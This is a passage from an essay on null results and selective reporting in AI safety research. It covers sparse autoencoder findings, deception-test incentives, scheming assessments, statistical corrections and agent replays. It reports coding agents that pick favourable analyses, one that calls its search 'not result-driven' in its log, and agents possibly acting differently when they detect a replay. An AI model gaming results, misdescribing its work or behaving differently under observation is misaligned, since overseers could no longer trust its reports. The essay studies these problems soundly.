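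In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on prompts that included certain jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and tested the probes on different jailbreaks. An ordinary probe using all the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

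Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic research on SAEs lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They called their result disheartening, but said it would not have been enough on its own to change their direction. They also relied on null results from other projects, including the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, as well as work on steering a model's output and removing knowledge from it.

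A rough calculation shows how much the other reports could matter. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that SAEs are broadly useful. If they are, an SAE beats the baseline on half of all tasks, and if they aren't, it does so on 5%. One null result lowers this person's confidence to 34%, and four lower it to 7%. If three of the four had stayed in file drawers, the case for changing direction would have been much weaker. (The probabilities are assumed for illustration.)

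That calculation holds only if the four results are independent, and the real ones weren't entirely independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind report and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Both projects also relied mainly on closely related versions of one language model and on the same collection of SAEs, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with a different model.

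Smith and colleagues also argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat good baselines. This inference is fair in a field where people are eager to publish successes, because a lack of published successes then suggests that few exist.

### What the null results implied

Much of the later debate was about what the DeepMind result meant. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might have failed the test. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier works better on new kinds of data if it depends on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He thought that when a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, researchers should usually become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

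Nanda replied that several failed applications and known flaws in SAEs, not this one experiment, had changed his mind. He also thought the size of the gap counted against SAEs because it implied they had failed to find the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. The same null result could therefore justify moving people from SAEs to other interpretability tools, or out of interpretability altogether.

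Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defended SAEs differently in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They pointed out that the null results came from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting harmful intent, while the positive results came from tasks of finding out which concepts matter, such as what makes people click on a headline. A probe on the original activations has an advantage when the concept is known, because an SAE loses some information when it reconstructs them, but the probe can't suggest a concept nobody has thought of.

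The distinction is useful, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, so it needs testing on new tasks. The positive results may also be unrepresentative, because readers hear about SAE projects that discovered something interesting and may not hear about those that discovered nothing. One participant in the exchange with Marks said it was still unclear whether SAEs were better than other techniques at generating hypotheses.

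More null results followed, including one from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

Google DeepMind continued to release SAEs for other researchers, although basic research on them remained a low priority. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced a larger collection in December 2025. In the same month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now works on specific safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this pragmatic approach as a separate agenda.

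A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. By the same reasoning, a funder that cut an agenda after every null result might stop good work whose tools were still immature. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones.

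The case shows that published null results can redirect effort, but not how often they do. If an agenda keeps its funding because its null results are unpublished, outsiders have no similar case to study.

### When the unwelcome result is positive

Researchers in the examples so far hoped for positive findings, but those in alignment research may hope for null results. A company that tests whether its new model deceives users would rather find no deception. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who is reporting.

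| Who runs the test | What they test | Unwelcome result | Effect if it goes unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor of a training method | Whether the method reduces flattery | Null | The method looks better than it is |
| Advocate of a rival method | Whether the method reduces flattery | Positive | The method looks worse than it is |
| Company about to release a model | Whether the model deceives users | Positive | The model looks safer than it is |
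| Researcher who specialises in deception | Whether the model deceives users | Null | Deception looks more common than it is |

The table describes incentives, not measured behaviour. People often act against their incentives, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they reported null results for a tool they had invested heavily in.

Suppose a company and an outside group each run the same 40 tests for deception, and 10 of the tests detect it. The company reports all 30 null results and 2 of the positive findings, so deception appears in 6% of its published tests. The outside group reports all 10 positive findings and 6 of the null results, so deception appears in 63% of its published tests. The true figure is 25%, and neither group has reported anything false. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

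How readers should interpret published results depends on how researchers chose which ones to publish. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. A reporter flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have described those three flips however they landed, there is an 89% chance that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is only 6%.

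A reader who is wrong about the reporter's rule can therefore be badly misled by true statements. Davis adds that with enough flips, a selective reporter can make a trusting reader believe almost anything. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will land tails about 100 times in 10,000 flips. Similarly, a group of AI agents could run 10,000 experiments on a method that works 1% of the time, and the agents' owner would have about 100 successes to report.

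Selection does much less harm when readers know about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that selection readers anticipate can make evidence more or less accurate, depending on the distribution of errors, and makes it more accurate in standard cases with normally distributed errors. For example, suppose a score is the best of ten measurements of the same method, with independent, normally distributed errors. A reader who knows this can subtract the expected excess of 1.5 standard deviations. The typical remaining error is about 40% smaller than that of one measurement chosen at random, though still nearly twice that of the average of all ten.

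### Selective reporting by a whole community

If only a few people report selectively, readers may notice that their reports differ from everyone else's. Davis is more worried about communities in which most people filter evidence in the same direction, even when each of them means to be honest.

The essay imagines a society with two political factions, the Blues and the Greens. A third of all facts seem to support the Blues, a third the Greens, and a third support neither. People in a Green city face social punishment if they report more than one blue fact for every three green ones. Someone who reports facts as they come will break this limit and look like a Blue partisan, so people who want to avoid punishment leave out most of the blue facts.

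Davis then supposes that nine facts bear on some public decision: three green, three blue and three neutral. Green partisans report only the green and neutral facts. People who are more careful about the truth but still respect the limit can each report one blue fact. They don't all pick the same one, so all nine facts are reported, but each blue fact comes up only a third as often as the others.

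To measure the damage, Davis scores each discussion by its entropy, which is higher when a discussion covers more facts and covers them more evenly. The partisans score 2.58, the careful group 3.03, and a discussion with no social pressure 3.17. Davis warns that these modelling assumptions are made up. The score also doesn't account for how people read the discussion. Someone who lists each distinct fact once will get the right proportions from the careful group, but someone who counts mentions will think only one fact in seven is blue.

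The essay is about political pressure, but colleagues and funders could have a similar effect on a research agenda. If everyone working on the agenda feels able to publish only one discouraging result for every three encouraging ones, hiring more people will produce more reports with the same slant. A reader would learn more from a group whose funding doesn't depend on the agenda.

Davis's partial remedy is for people to tell one another how they filter what they report, if they can do so without being punished. A group that says it publishes only the hazards it finds will mislead readers less than one that appears to publish everything.

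### Steering research that agents carry out

Choosing between agendas may become harder as agents do more of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical programme in which each generation of agents helps to establish whether the next one is safe. The programme ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. People set the research directions at first. Later, agents propose directions and do most of the work, and people act more like a funding body evaluating the results of its grants.

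Bowkis and colleagues say that steering a body of research lacks clear criteria for success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. The people steering it have to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

Missing null results make it harder to decide how to divide effort between alignment agendas, as they did for the fund comparing agendas A and B. The decision would still be difficult if every result were reported, because the fund might not know how well the benchmarks predict a more powerful model's behavior after release.

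Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining evidence from studies that could all be wrong for the same reason. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

The effect can be large. Suppose an agent is initially as likely as not to be scheming, and each paper's test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if it isn't and 40% of the time if it is. Ten independent reassuring results would reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there was initially a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time whether or not the agent is scheming. After the same ten results, the probability of scheming is about 9%, and no number of further papers based on the theory can bring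 it much lower. (The probabilities are assumed for illustration.)

This problem would remain even if all ten papers were correct and every experiment had been reported. Agents that share training data and weights may make the same mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and different projects use the same methods. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would keep the connections manageable, but Bowkis and colleagues note that this means trusting whichever agent picked them. Null results from research that doesn't use the shared theory would be especially valuable because they could reveal flaws in that theory.

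Alignment research also lacks safe feedback on its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have often backed bad ideas, such as the ether, and that later experiments have often corrected them. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. This risk would exist even if researchers reported every null result, but it makes unreported ones more harmful because there may be no later chance to learn from the failure.

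In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic about the parts of alignment research that resemble ordinary science, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. The sparse autoencoder case fits that view. Researchers could check whether a probe had recognised a harmful request, and a leading team changed its priorities because of several null results of this kind. They have no similar way to check whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it has the chance to do serious harm.

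## Which null results are worth reporting

If researchers reported every null result, readers would have far more to read. The laboratory that ran one test on each of 10,000 training methods got 1,250 positive findings and 8,750 null results. Publishing all 8,750 could make the useful ones hard to find among thousands that provide almost no evidence.

Mitchell (2014), writing about social psychology in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications*, argued that unsuccessful experiments have no meaningful scientific value. He reasoned that so many practical mistakes can ruin an experiment that the most likely explanation for a failed replication is always that the replicator made one. The same worry applies to AI agents, whose bugs often look like null results.

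### How far a null result should move a reader

As in the model by Nissen and colleagues, the value of a null result depends on how much more often a useless method produces one than a method that works:

strength of a null result = (1 − false positive rate) / (1 − power)

A reader divides the odds that the method works by this number, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. With a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A reader who was undecided about the anti-flattery method should lower the probability that it works from 50% to 17%. With 20% power the ratio is only 1.19, and the probability falls to 46%. (These figures and the other calculations about flattery and deception tests below are illustrations under assumed values.)

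Bugs make null results even weaker evidence. Suppose 30% of an agent's runs fail silently and return a null result whether or not the method works. A useless method then produces a null result 96.5% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95), and a working one 44% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20). The ratio of these two rates is about 2.2, down from 4.75 without the bugs.

| Power | No silent failures | 30% of runs fail silently | 80% of runs fail silently |
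|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4.75 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

More data can't make up for the bugs. If 30% of runs fail silently, even a test with perfect power has a ratio of only 3.2. The last column is pessimistic because it treats every failure in the earlier benchmark of coding agents as a silent null result.

Mitchell's conclusion does not follow from his premise, even if the premise is true. Suppose half of all runs fail silently, and a reader thinks a method has a 50% chance of working. After a null result from a test with 80% power, the reader should think there is a 63% chance that the run failed, so a bungle is the most likely explanation, as Mitchell says. But the reader should also lower the probability that the method works to 38%, because the runs that didn't fail would usually have detected a real effect. A null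 result is worthless only if every run fails, or if the test is no better than chance at telling working methods from useless ones.

Esarey (2014), in *What does a failed replication really mean?*, rejected Mitchell's main claim but saw some truth in the argument. One valid point is that silent failures weaken null results more than positive findings. A run that always returns a null result never produces a false success, so a positive finding still multiplies the odds by 16. But other mistakes do create false successes, such as testing a model on its own training data. *Jason Mitchell's essay* (2014), a blog post in reply, sensibly recommends that readers adjust their beliefs by degrees and allow for errors in both the original experiment and the replication.

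*The Certainty Bound* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Mitchell's, arguing that null results are more informative than significant ones in any field where most positive findings are false. In its example, 10% of hypotheses are true and tests have 35% power. A null result is then right 93% of the time and a positive finding only 44% of the time.

These percentages are correct, but they mostly reflect the prior. Someone who declared every hypothesis false without running any experiments would be right 90% of the time, so the null result adds only 3 percentage points. The positive finding adds 34 points, raising the probability that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 44%.

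A null result can be stronger evidence than a positive one when power is very high. Abadie (2018) argues in *On Statistical Non-Significance* that non-significant results are more informative than significant ones in many common situations. If a method either works or doesn't, and the false positive rate is 5%, a null result is the stronger evidence once power exceeds 95%. At 99% power, a null result divides the odds that the method works by 95, while a positive result multiplies them by about 20.

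### The smallest effect that matters

A useful null report states the smallest effect that would matter and shows whether the experiment could have detected it, because statistical power depends on the size of the effect.

An equivalence test does this by reversing the usual burden of proof. It assumes that the effect is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the researcher has to show that it is smaller. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Pawel and colleagues used such tests on the repeated cancer experiments.

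Suppose a reduction in flattery of less than 3 percentage points would make no difference to users. One agent scores the trained and untrained models on 5,000 prompts each and finds a reduction of half a point. If each model flatters about half the time, the 90% interval runs from an increase of about 1 point to a reduction of about 2, so the test passes. Another agent gets the same half-point estimate from 40 prompts per model. Its interval runs from an increase of 18 points to a reduction of 19, so the result is inconclusive.

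*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that too small a margin greatly reduces power, while too large a margin makes the claim meaningless. If the method has no effect, the 5,000-prompt experiment would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin about 82% of the time. It could never pass with a 1-point margin, because the interval would be wider than the margin. The agent would need about 45,000 prompts per model to pass 82% of the time at that margin.

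A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any null result pass. A company that wanted to report no meaningful deception could decide afterwards that only a 10-point increase counts. To prevent this, *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) recommends asking independent experts or other affected people for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful.

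Fitzgerald also ran equivalence tests on 876 estimates behind 135 null claims in five leading economics journals, with margins based on a common benchmark for a "small" effect. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed, depending on how he ran the tests. About a third came from analyses with less than 50% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A failed equivalence test means there wasn't good evidence for claiming no effect, though it doesn't show that an effect exists.

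Economists seem to know this. When Fitzgerald asked 62 researchers about failure rates, the median respondent considered 11–13% acceptable but predicted 35–38%. Yet in a wider sample of 279 null claims from article abstracts, over 72% were stated without any qualification, such as a mention of statistical significance or weak evidence.

Readers can often do a rough version of the test themselves with the estimate, its standard error and a threshold for what matters. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, calls a null claim "bounded" if the confidence interval excludes every effect that matters and "vacuous" if it doesn't. In Tan's example, when a company's rating goes up by one band, its performance score rises by 0.008, with a standard error of 0.013. The 95% interval runs from −0.018 to 0.034. If a change of 0.02 matters, the study has ruled out meaningful harm but not a meaningful benefit,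 so it doesn't support a claim of "no effect".

Tan wants authors to state the threshold before they present any results. He argues that authors who don't state a threshold still use one, because when they claim "no effect" they treat every value inside the interval as negligible, however wide the interval is. He admits that for sixteen years he read the insignificant results in his own doctoral thesis as zeros.

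### Positive controls and the number of attempts

Equivalence tests don't detect bugs. If an agent mistakenly loads the untrained model twice and scores both copies on 5,000 prompts, the difference will be close to zero and will usually pass the test. The broken experiment then looks like precise evidence that the training had no meaningful effect.

A positive control can expose this kind of failure. The agent runs the same procedure on a case where the effect is known to exist, for example with a training method that reliably reduces flattery. If the procedure finds no effect there, the null result for the new method counts for nothing. (A negative control does the reverse, by checking how often the procedure reports an effect that isn't there.)

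Suppose 30% of runs fail silently, and a control run alongside each experiment exposes nine in ten of those failures without ever rejecting a working set-up. Discarding the exposed failures leaves about 4% of the remaining runs broken. A null result's likelihood ratio in favor of no effect then rises from 2.2 to 4.1 at 80% power, and from 2.9 to nearly 11 at 95% power.

The control should use the same code as the experiment for training, loading and scoring, since a separate script would miss the bug that loaded the wrong model. Its known effect should also be about as small as the one that matters. Detecting a 30-point drop in flattery shows that the scoring works, but not that the experiment could have detected a 3-point drop.

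A null report should also state the number of attempts, because people can select null results as easily as positive ones. Suppose a company tests a deceptive model ten times, using a test for deception with 80% power. It has an 89% chance of getting at least one null result. If it reports only that one, a reader who knows about the ten attempts should divide the odds of deception by just 1.1, rather than the 4.75 that would be right if the company had run the test once.

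When researchers report every attempt, even weak null results can add up to useful evidence. Nine independent null results at 20% power have a combined ratio of 4.7, about the same as one at 80% power. The combined ratio is this high only if the experiments fail independently. If there is a 30% chance that one shared bug has broken all nine, it falls to 1.9.

### Does it help to publish only surprising results?

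A null result takes time to read, even if it provides some evidence. De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, argued that a field might learn more per paper by leaving many results unpublished.

One simulation had many teams measure the same effect, with a true size of 0.3 standard deviations and 50 participants per study. A team published only if its result differed significantly from the average of everything published so far. Null results can still be published under this rule, because the first papers tend to exaggerate the effect and a study that finds nothing may then differ enough from their average. Published results swing from too high to too low, but their average soon settles near the true effect.

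After 40 papers, the typical error in this average was 0.017 standard deviations when teams published selectively and 0.022 when they published everything. Teams that published everything needed 68 papers to bring the error down to 0.017. But producing the 40 selected papers took an average of 704 studies. If teams had published all 704, the typical error would have been 0.005.

van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, used the same simulation to argue for the opposite policy. They objected that selective publishing took 17.6 times as many studies to produce the same number of papers. They then simulated an effect of zero, with researchers stopping once the published record had ruled out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more. This took about 4 studies when teams published everything and 114 when they published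 selectively.

They also pointed out that readers see one set of papers, not the average of 5,000 simulations. Selected results disagree with one another so much that a reader would calculate a standard error of 0.051 after 40 papers, compared with 0.023 if teams published everything. This is a weaker objection to the accuracy of the selected record. Readers would be less certain than they could be, and might look for reasons behind disagreements that selection had created, but their estimate would not necessarily be further from the truth.

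The two sides disagree mainly about what is scarce, and each is right by its own measure. De Winter and Happee assume that a field can handle only so many papers on one question, so they compare the policies after an equal number of papers. Van Assen and colleagues assume that running studies takes more resources than handling the papers, and that statistical methods can combine any number of results, so they count studies.

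Neither simulation supports the usual practice of leaving nonsignificant results unpublished. De Winter and Happee's rule works because teams test each new result against the current consensus. When the simulated teams instead published whatever differed significantly from zero, the average stayed too high by about 0.10, a third of the true effect. De Winter and Happee thought the self-correction they had assumed was probably unrealistic in many fields, and said they did not encourage selective publication.

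The argument for withholding results works only if reading them takes time or effort. Nissen and colleagues cite a result from decision theory that if information takes no time or effort to use, withholding it can't improve decisions on average. McElreath and Smaldino found a benefit in withholding null results from first tests. This benefit arises when the false positive rate is lower than the chance of missing a real effect, at least if true hypotheses and replications are both rare. At a 5% false positive rate, it disappears once statistical power exceeds 95%, because the chance of missing a real effect is then below 5%.

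To save readers' attention without discarding results, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, suggest that journals publish only surprising findings and that a "repository of unsurprising results" hold the rest. Researchers would need some reward for using the repository, or they might avoid expensive experiments that were unlikely to reach a journal. Suppose an experiment costs a researcher 30% of what a journal publication is worth, and 10% of such experiments give surprising results. By the paper's payoff formula, each repository entry would have to be worth at least 22% of a journal publication for the researcher to break even.

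### Cheap write-ups and cheap mistakes

AI agents make null reports easier to write and read. An agent can fill in a standard form from its log, and another can search thousands of forms and combine the results. De Winter and Happee's limit on the number of papers then matters much less, because a person can read the combined estimate without reading the 704 studies behind it.

But agents also make bad null results easier to produce. Suppose an archive contains nine broken runs for every sound null result at 80% power, and its entries don't show which are which. Retrieving an entry should then lower a reader's odds that the effect is real by a factor of only 1.08, so the sound results lose nearly all their value. This is a more serious problem than having too many results to read, and faster reading won't solve it.

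Requiring evidence that each experiment worked would help. In Chen and colleagues' system, an extra half-hour run as a positive control would cost about $2. A large equivalence test is harder to afford if each data point requires a new training run, so many agents would still have to label their results inconclusive. Those results could be useful when combined, provided nobody presented them as evidence that the method had failed.

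Journals considered similar rules long before AI agents. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017), which proposes following a non-significant result with an equivalence test, describes two earlier proposals. In 2000, Shields suggested that journals print short null reports in a special section if the study had enough power to test its original hypothesis. In 2006, Ioannidis proposed reversing the usual priorities by printing brief null results promptly and keeping positive findings online only until someone independently replicated them. Shields's power requirement suits an archive of agent experiments better, because Ioannidis's proposal doesn't address silent failures or weak tests.

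### Proposals in AI safety

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed a registry linked to a journal. Researchers would submit their plans in advance, and the journal would guarantee publication whether or not the results were null. The post suggested that this record would help people avoid repeating work and might also help automated researchers, which could combine thousands of small studies to forecast how an AI system will behave.

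The post then listed many difficulties with its proposal and concluded that it "doesn't seem like a very good idea" given the drawbacks and the chance of success. A failed project provides almost no evidence unless its researchers were competent, so someone would have to review each submission, and the best reviewers might have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private. Publishing dangerous findings could cause harm, while omitting them could leave visible gaps that show others where to look. Researchers might also not bother to write up null results for a venue their colleagues didn't respect.

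Agents have weakened some of these objections. They can draft the reports, and automated checks of positive controls could do part of the reviewing. But agents don't solve the problems of private research, dangerous findings or low prestige.

As a cheaper alternative, the post suggested small grants for writing up null results and public support from high-status researchers. The sparse autoencoder case is some evidence for the second idea, since a leading team's null results attracted wide discussion without a registry. A less prominent group might have received less attention.

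*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, from a group called TAIRC, proposes a reporting standard instead of a new journal. It distinguishes negative results, which come from sound tests, from invalid results, which come from tests too flawed to support a conclusion. Evaluators would publish negative results, label inconclusive results as such, and rerun tests with fixable faults. They could delay publishing details that would expose an unfixed security flaw.

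Each report would identify the exact claim, the model version, the prompts and settings, the baseline and the other explanations that the evaluators checked. The model version is especially important because a method that fails on one model may work on its successor. For the same reason, TAIRC wants the original result to stay in the record alongside any later correction. TAIRC calls this a proposed standard and says it has not yet produced or validated such a framework.

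## Ways to correct for attempts that were not reported

A reporting standard helps only with results that someone chooses to report. Often a reader has one positive finding, its p-value and no list of the attempts that failed. Repeating the experiment, computing an m-value or auditing the logs can each help. It may also be possible to estimate how much the search inflated the finding, or to set up the research so that hidden attempts do less damage. (The figures below for flattery experiments and for the laboratory are illustrations under assumed values.)

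### Replaying the agent

In *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026), Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich correct an agent's p-values by rerunning the agent on different data.

They first measured how much agents' findings need correcting. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme meant to help people find work, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and health, at either 6 or 12 months. They then asked four agents to explore the data and supply a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. In the same prompt, they encouraged the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was.

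| Agent | Runs that reported a significant effect | Independent tests that would give the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

The last column assumes a 5% false positive rate per test. Its figures are for rough scale and are not a count of what the agents ran.

Suppose an agent has scores for 2,000 prompts and reports that a method reduces flattery on opinion questions, with p = 0.02. To correct this p-value, someone draws many random subsets of 200 prompts. They run the agent's final code on each subset, which takes almost no time, and sort the subsets by whether the reported analysis gives a p-value of 0.02 or lower. They then restart the agent from the original prompt on subsets from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

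An agent that ignores the results when choosing its analysis should choose this one equally often in both piles. Suppose it instead does so for 30% of the favourable subsets and 5% of the others. The corrected p-value is:

corrected p = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here a is 30% and b is 5%, so the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.11. The formula works because a valid test of a useless method gives a p-value of 0.02 or lower in 2% of datasets. The corrected p-value is the share of datasets in which the result looks at least this good, out of those on which the agent would have reported this analysis.

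Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-6-Luna, with 640 replays for each simulated trial. It cut the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. They also took data from three published economics experiments and ensured the treatment had no effect by shuffling who received it or inventing a treatment that never took place. On these data, the correction cut the rate from 97% to 5.9%. Luna was so selective in the simulated trials that the median correction multiplied the p-value by 19, which turns a reported p-value of 0.0026 into about 0.05.

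The correction also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance would have detected the effect 79% of the time, while the replay test rejected its null hypothesis 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The replay test rejected less often partly because Luna sometimes reported an outcome that the programme had not changed.

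Even so, the trade is a good one. If a tenth of all programmes worked and had the smaller effect, the PPV of Luna's uncorrected findings would be about 10%, no better than the prior. After correction it would be between 50% and 75%, depending on whether the corrected false positive rate is nearer 5% or the 2% that Gunsilius and colleagues found with fewer replays. (This calculation treats every rejection for a working programme as a true finding.)

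Replay can also reveal selection that an agent does not disclose in its log. In a test on the immigration data, Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate. Luna described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but in the replays it was about 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked at least as good as the reported one. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, and the finding remained statistically significant. In another test, on data from a classic study of minimum wages, the correction raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, and the result was no longer significant after accounting for uncertainty in the replays.

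The method doesn't require knowing what kind of pressure affects an agent, which is useful because this varies between models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' persona experiment on three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again leaned towards its persona's opinion, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did not. Yet GPT-6-Luna reported a false effect in 98% of trials when prompted for something compelling.

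### When replay fails

The correction assumes that the agent favours a good-looking analysis about as strongly on 200 prompts as on 2,000. This could fail if the full data contain a pattern too faint to see in the subsets. For instance, a small increase in flattery on factual questions might lead the agent to choose opinion questions in the original run but not in the replays. More replays wouldn't help, because they would still measure the agent's behaviour on the subsets rather than on the full data. If the agent is more selective on the subsets than on the full data, the corrected p-value is too high and the test is merely conservative.

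The agent also has to repeat the reported analysis in enough replays to allow an estimate. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, Luna did not repeat its original analysis in any replay, so no estimate was possible and the finding counted as non-significant. Vague prompts make such failures more likely.

The replayed agents have to describe their analyses truthfully and judge correctly whether those analyses match the original, although a stronger model can check those judgments. If an agent recognised replays and behaved more carefully in them, the correction would be too small. Gunsilius and colleagues kept each agent in an isolated workspace with no sign that it was a replay.

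The most important thing the correction leaves out is the choices made by the person using the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that this person wrote the prompt without looking at the data and never revised it. For example, the agent might first report no overall benefit, and the user might then ask it to look only at opinion questions, where it finds one. If the agent is replayed from the revised prompt, it will analyse opinion questions every time, whatever the results. The two rates in the formula will be equal and the p-value won't change, even though the user chose to look at opinion questions because of the data. A user who runs the agent ten times and publishes one run also escapes the correction, unless the replays include all ten runs and the choice among them.

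### Running the procedure where there is nothing to find

A negative control can measure the effect of a search without anyone counting the attempts. Kamitani and Shirakawa, in their paper of July 2026, argue that researchers should invest in negative controls instead of more positive examples. They write γ for the probability that one analysis looks convincing when there is nothing to find, and m for the effective number of independent analyses. The effective false positive rate then follows the same formula as for the ten agents:

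1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ

With γ at 2%, 20 analyses have the one-in-three chance mentioned earlier of producing at least one false positive, and 35 have about a 50% chance. Leakage raises these chances. If a tenth of the analyses have access to the right answers, and each of those has a 50% chance of looking convincing, the average γ rises from 2% to 6.8%. Twenty analyses then have about a 76% chance of producing at least one false positive.

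Nobody knows m, and Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to count it. A negative control avoids the problem by measuring the false positive rate directly. In the flattery experiment, someone could randomly shuffle which answers are labeled as coming from the trained model, give the shuffled data to the agent with its usual prompt, and check whether it still reports a benefit. The share of shuffled datasets on which it does is the real false positive rate.

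Estimating an agent's false positive rate accurately takes many runs. If the agent reports a benefit on 2 of 40 shuffled datasets, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. With 20 of 400, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%. Far fewer runs are enough to detect a very high rate. If the rate is 40%, a positive finding multiplies the odds that a method works by at most 2.5, instead of 16.

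The control has to cover the whole procedure. Shuffling finished scores would reveal selective analysis, but not a bug in the scoring script that gives a higher score to whichever model it loads second. The control could catch that bug by running the script on two copies of the untrained model, with one labelled as trained. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly distinguish a shallow control, which only checks how often the generating system produces something convincing by itself, from one that repeats the entire analysis, including its selection rule.

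Polishing a result adds no evidence. The information about whether the method reduces flattery comes from the two models' recorded answers, which the agent then turns into scores, charts and text. Each of these steps can lose information but can't add any, a principle known as the data-processing inequality. If the experiment used forty prompts, a better-written report still contains only the evidence from those forty prompts. A language model that grades the report adds no evidence if it sees nothing else, but it would add some if it reran the experiment.

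A test helps if a worthless result would fail it. Kamitani and Shirakawa give the example of an AI system that uses a person's brain activity to reconstruct what they saw. If judges ask only whether the picture looks realistic, a genuine reconstruction might pass 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. Passing is then almost worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If the judges instead have to use the picture to identify the original among 100 candidates, the pass rates might be 90% and 1%, for a likelihood ratio of 90.

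Such a test can still mislead. In a reanalysis that Kamitani and Shirakawa co-wrote, reconstructions that differed substantially from the originals beat a single alternative about 75% of the time, where chance was 50%. The test measured similarity with the same image features that the system used to build the reconstructions. On an independent measure, they did little better than chance.

A clean control isn't always available. Someone could test an anti-flattery method against sham training with randomly shuffled labels, but the sham training might make the model's answers shorter, and a grader might score shorter answers as less flattering. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls to bound the rate. They also warn that a rate measured on one kind of data may not apply to another.

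Cost is another limit when the search involves training models. Each run in Chen and colleagues' system costs $2, so a search through 150 methods costs about $300, and repeating it on 40 controls would cost about $12,000.

### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration limits the search by requiring researchers to file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect any data. A reader can then check whether the published analysis was the planned one. If the plan leaves no choices open, preregistration holds m at one in the formula above.

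Registering a plan doesn't make anyone publish the result, as the gaps in the economists' registry showed. With Registered Reports, the journal agrees to publish before the results are known, so authors have much less reason to hide a null result.

Human review of every plan would be very slow for agents that finish an experiment in half an hour. Registering a whole search may be more practical. The plan could let an agent try up to 150 methods on one benchmark, then require it to test the best one once on new questions and publish that result. The final test has its ordinary false positive rate no matter how many methods failed before it. Registering each method separately, as Chen and colleagues' system does, doesn't limit the number of attempts.

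### Preregistering for the next language model

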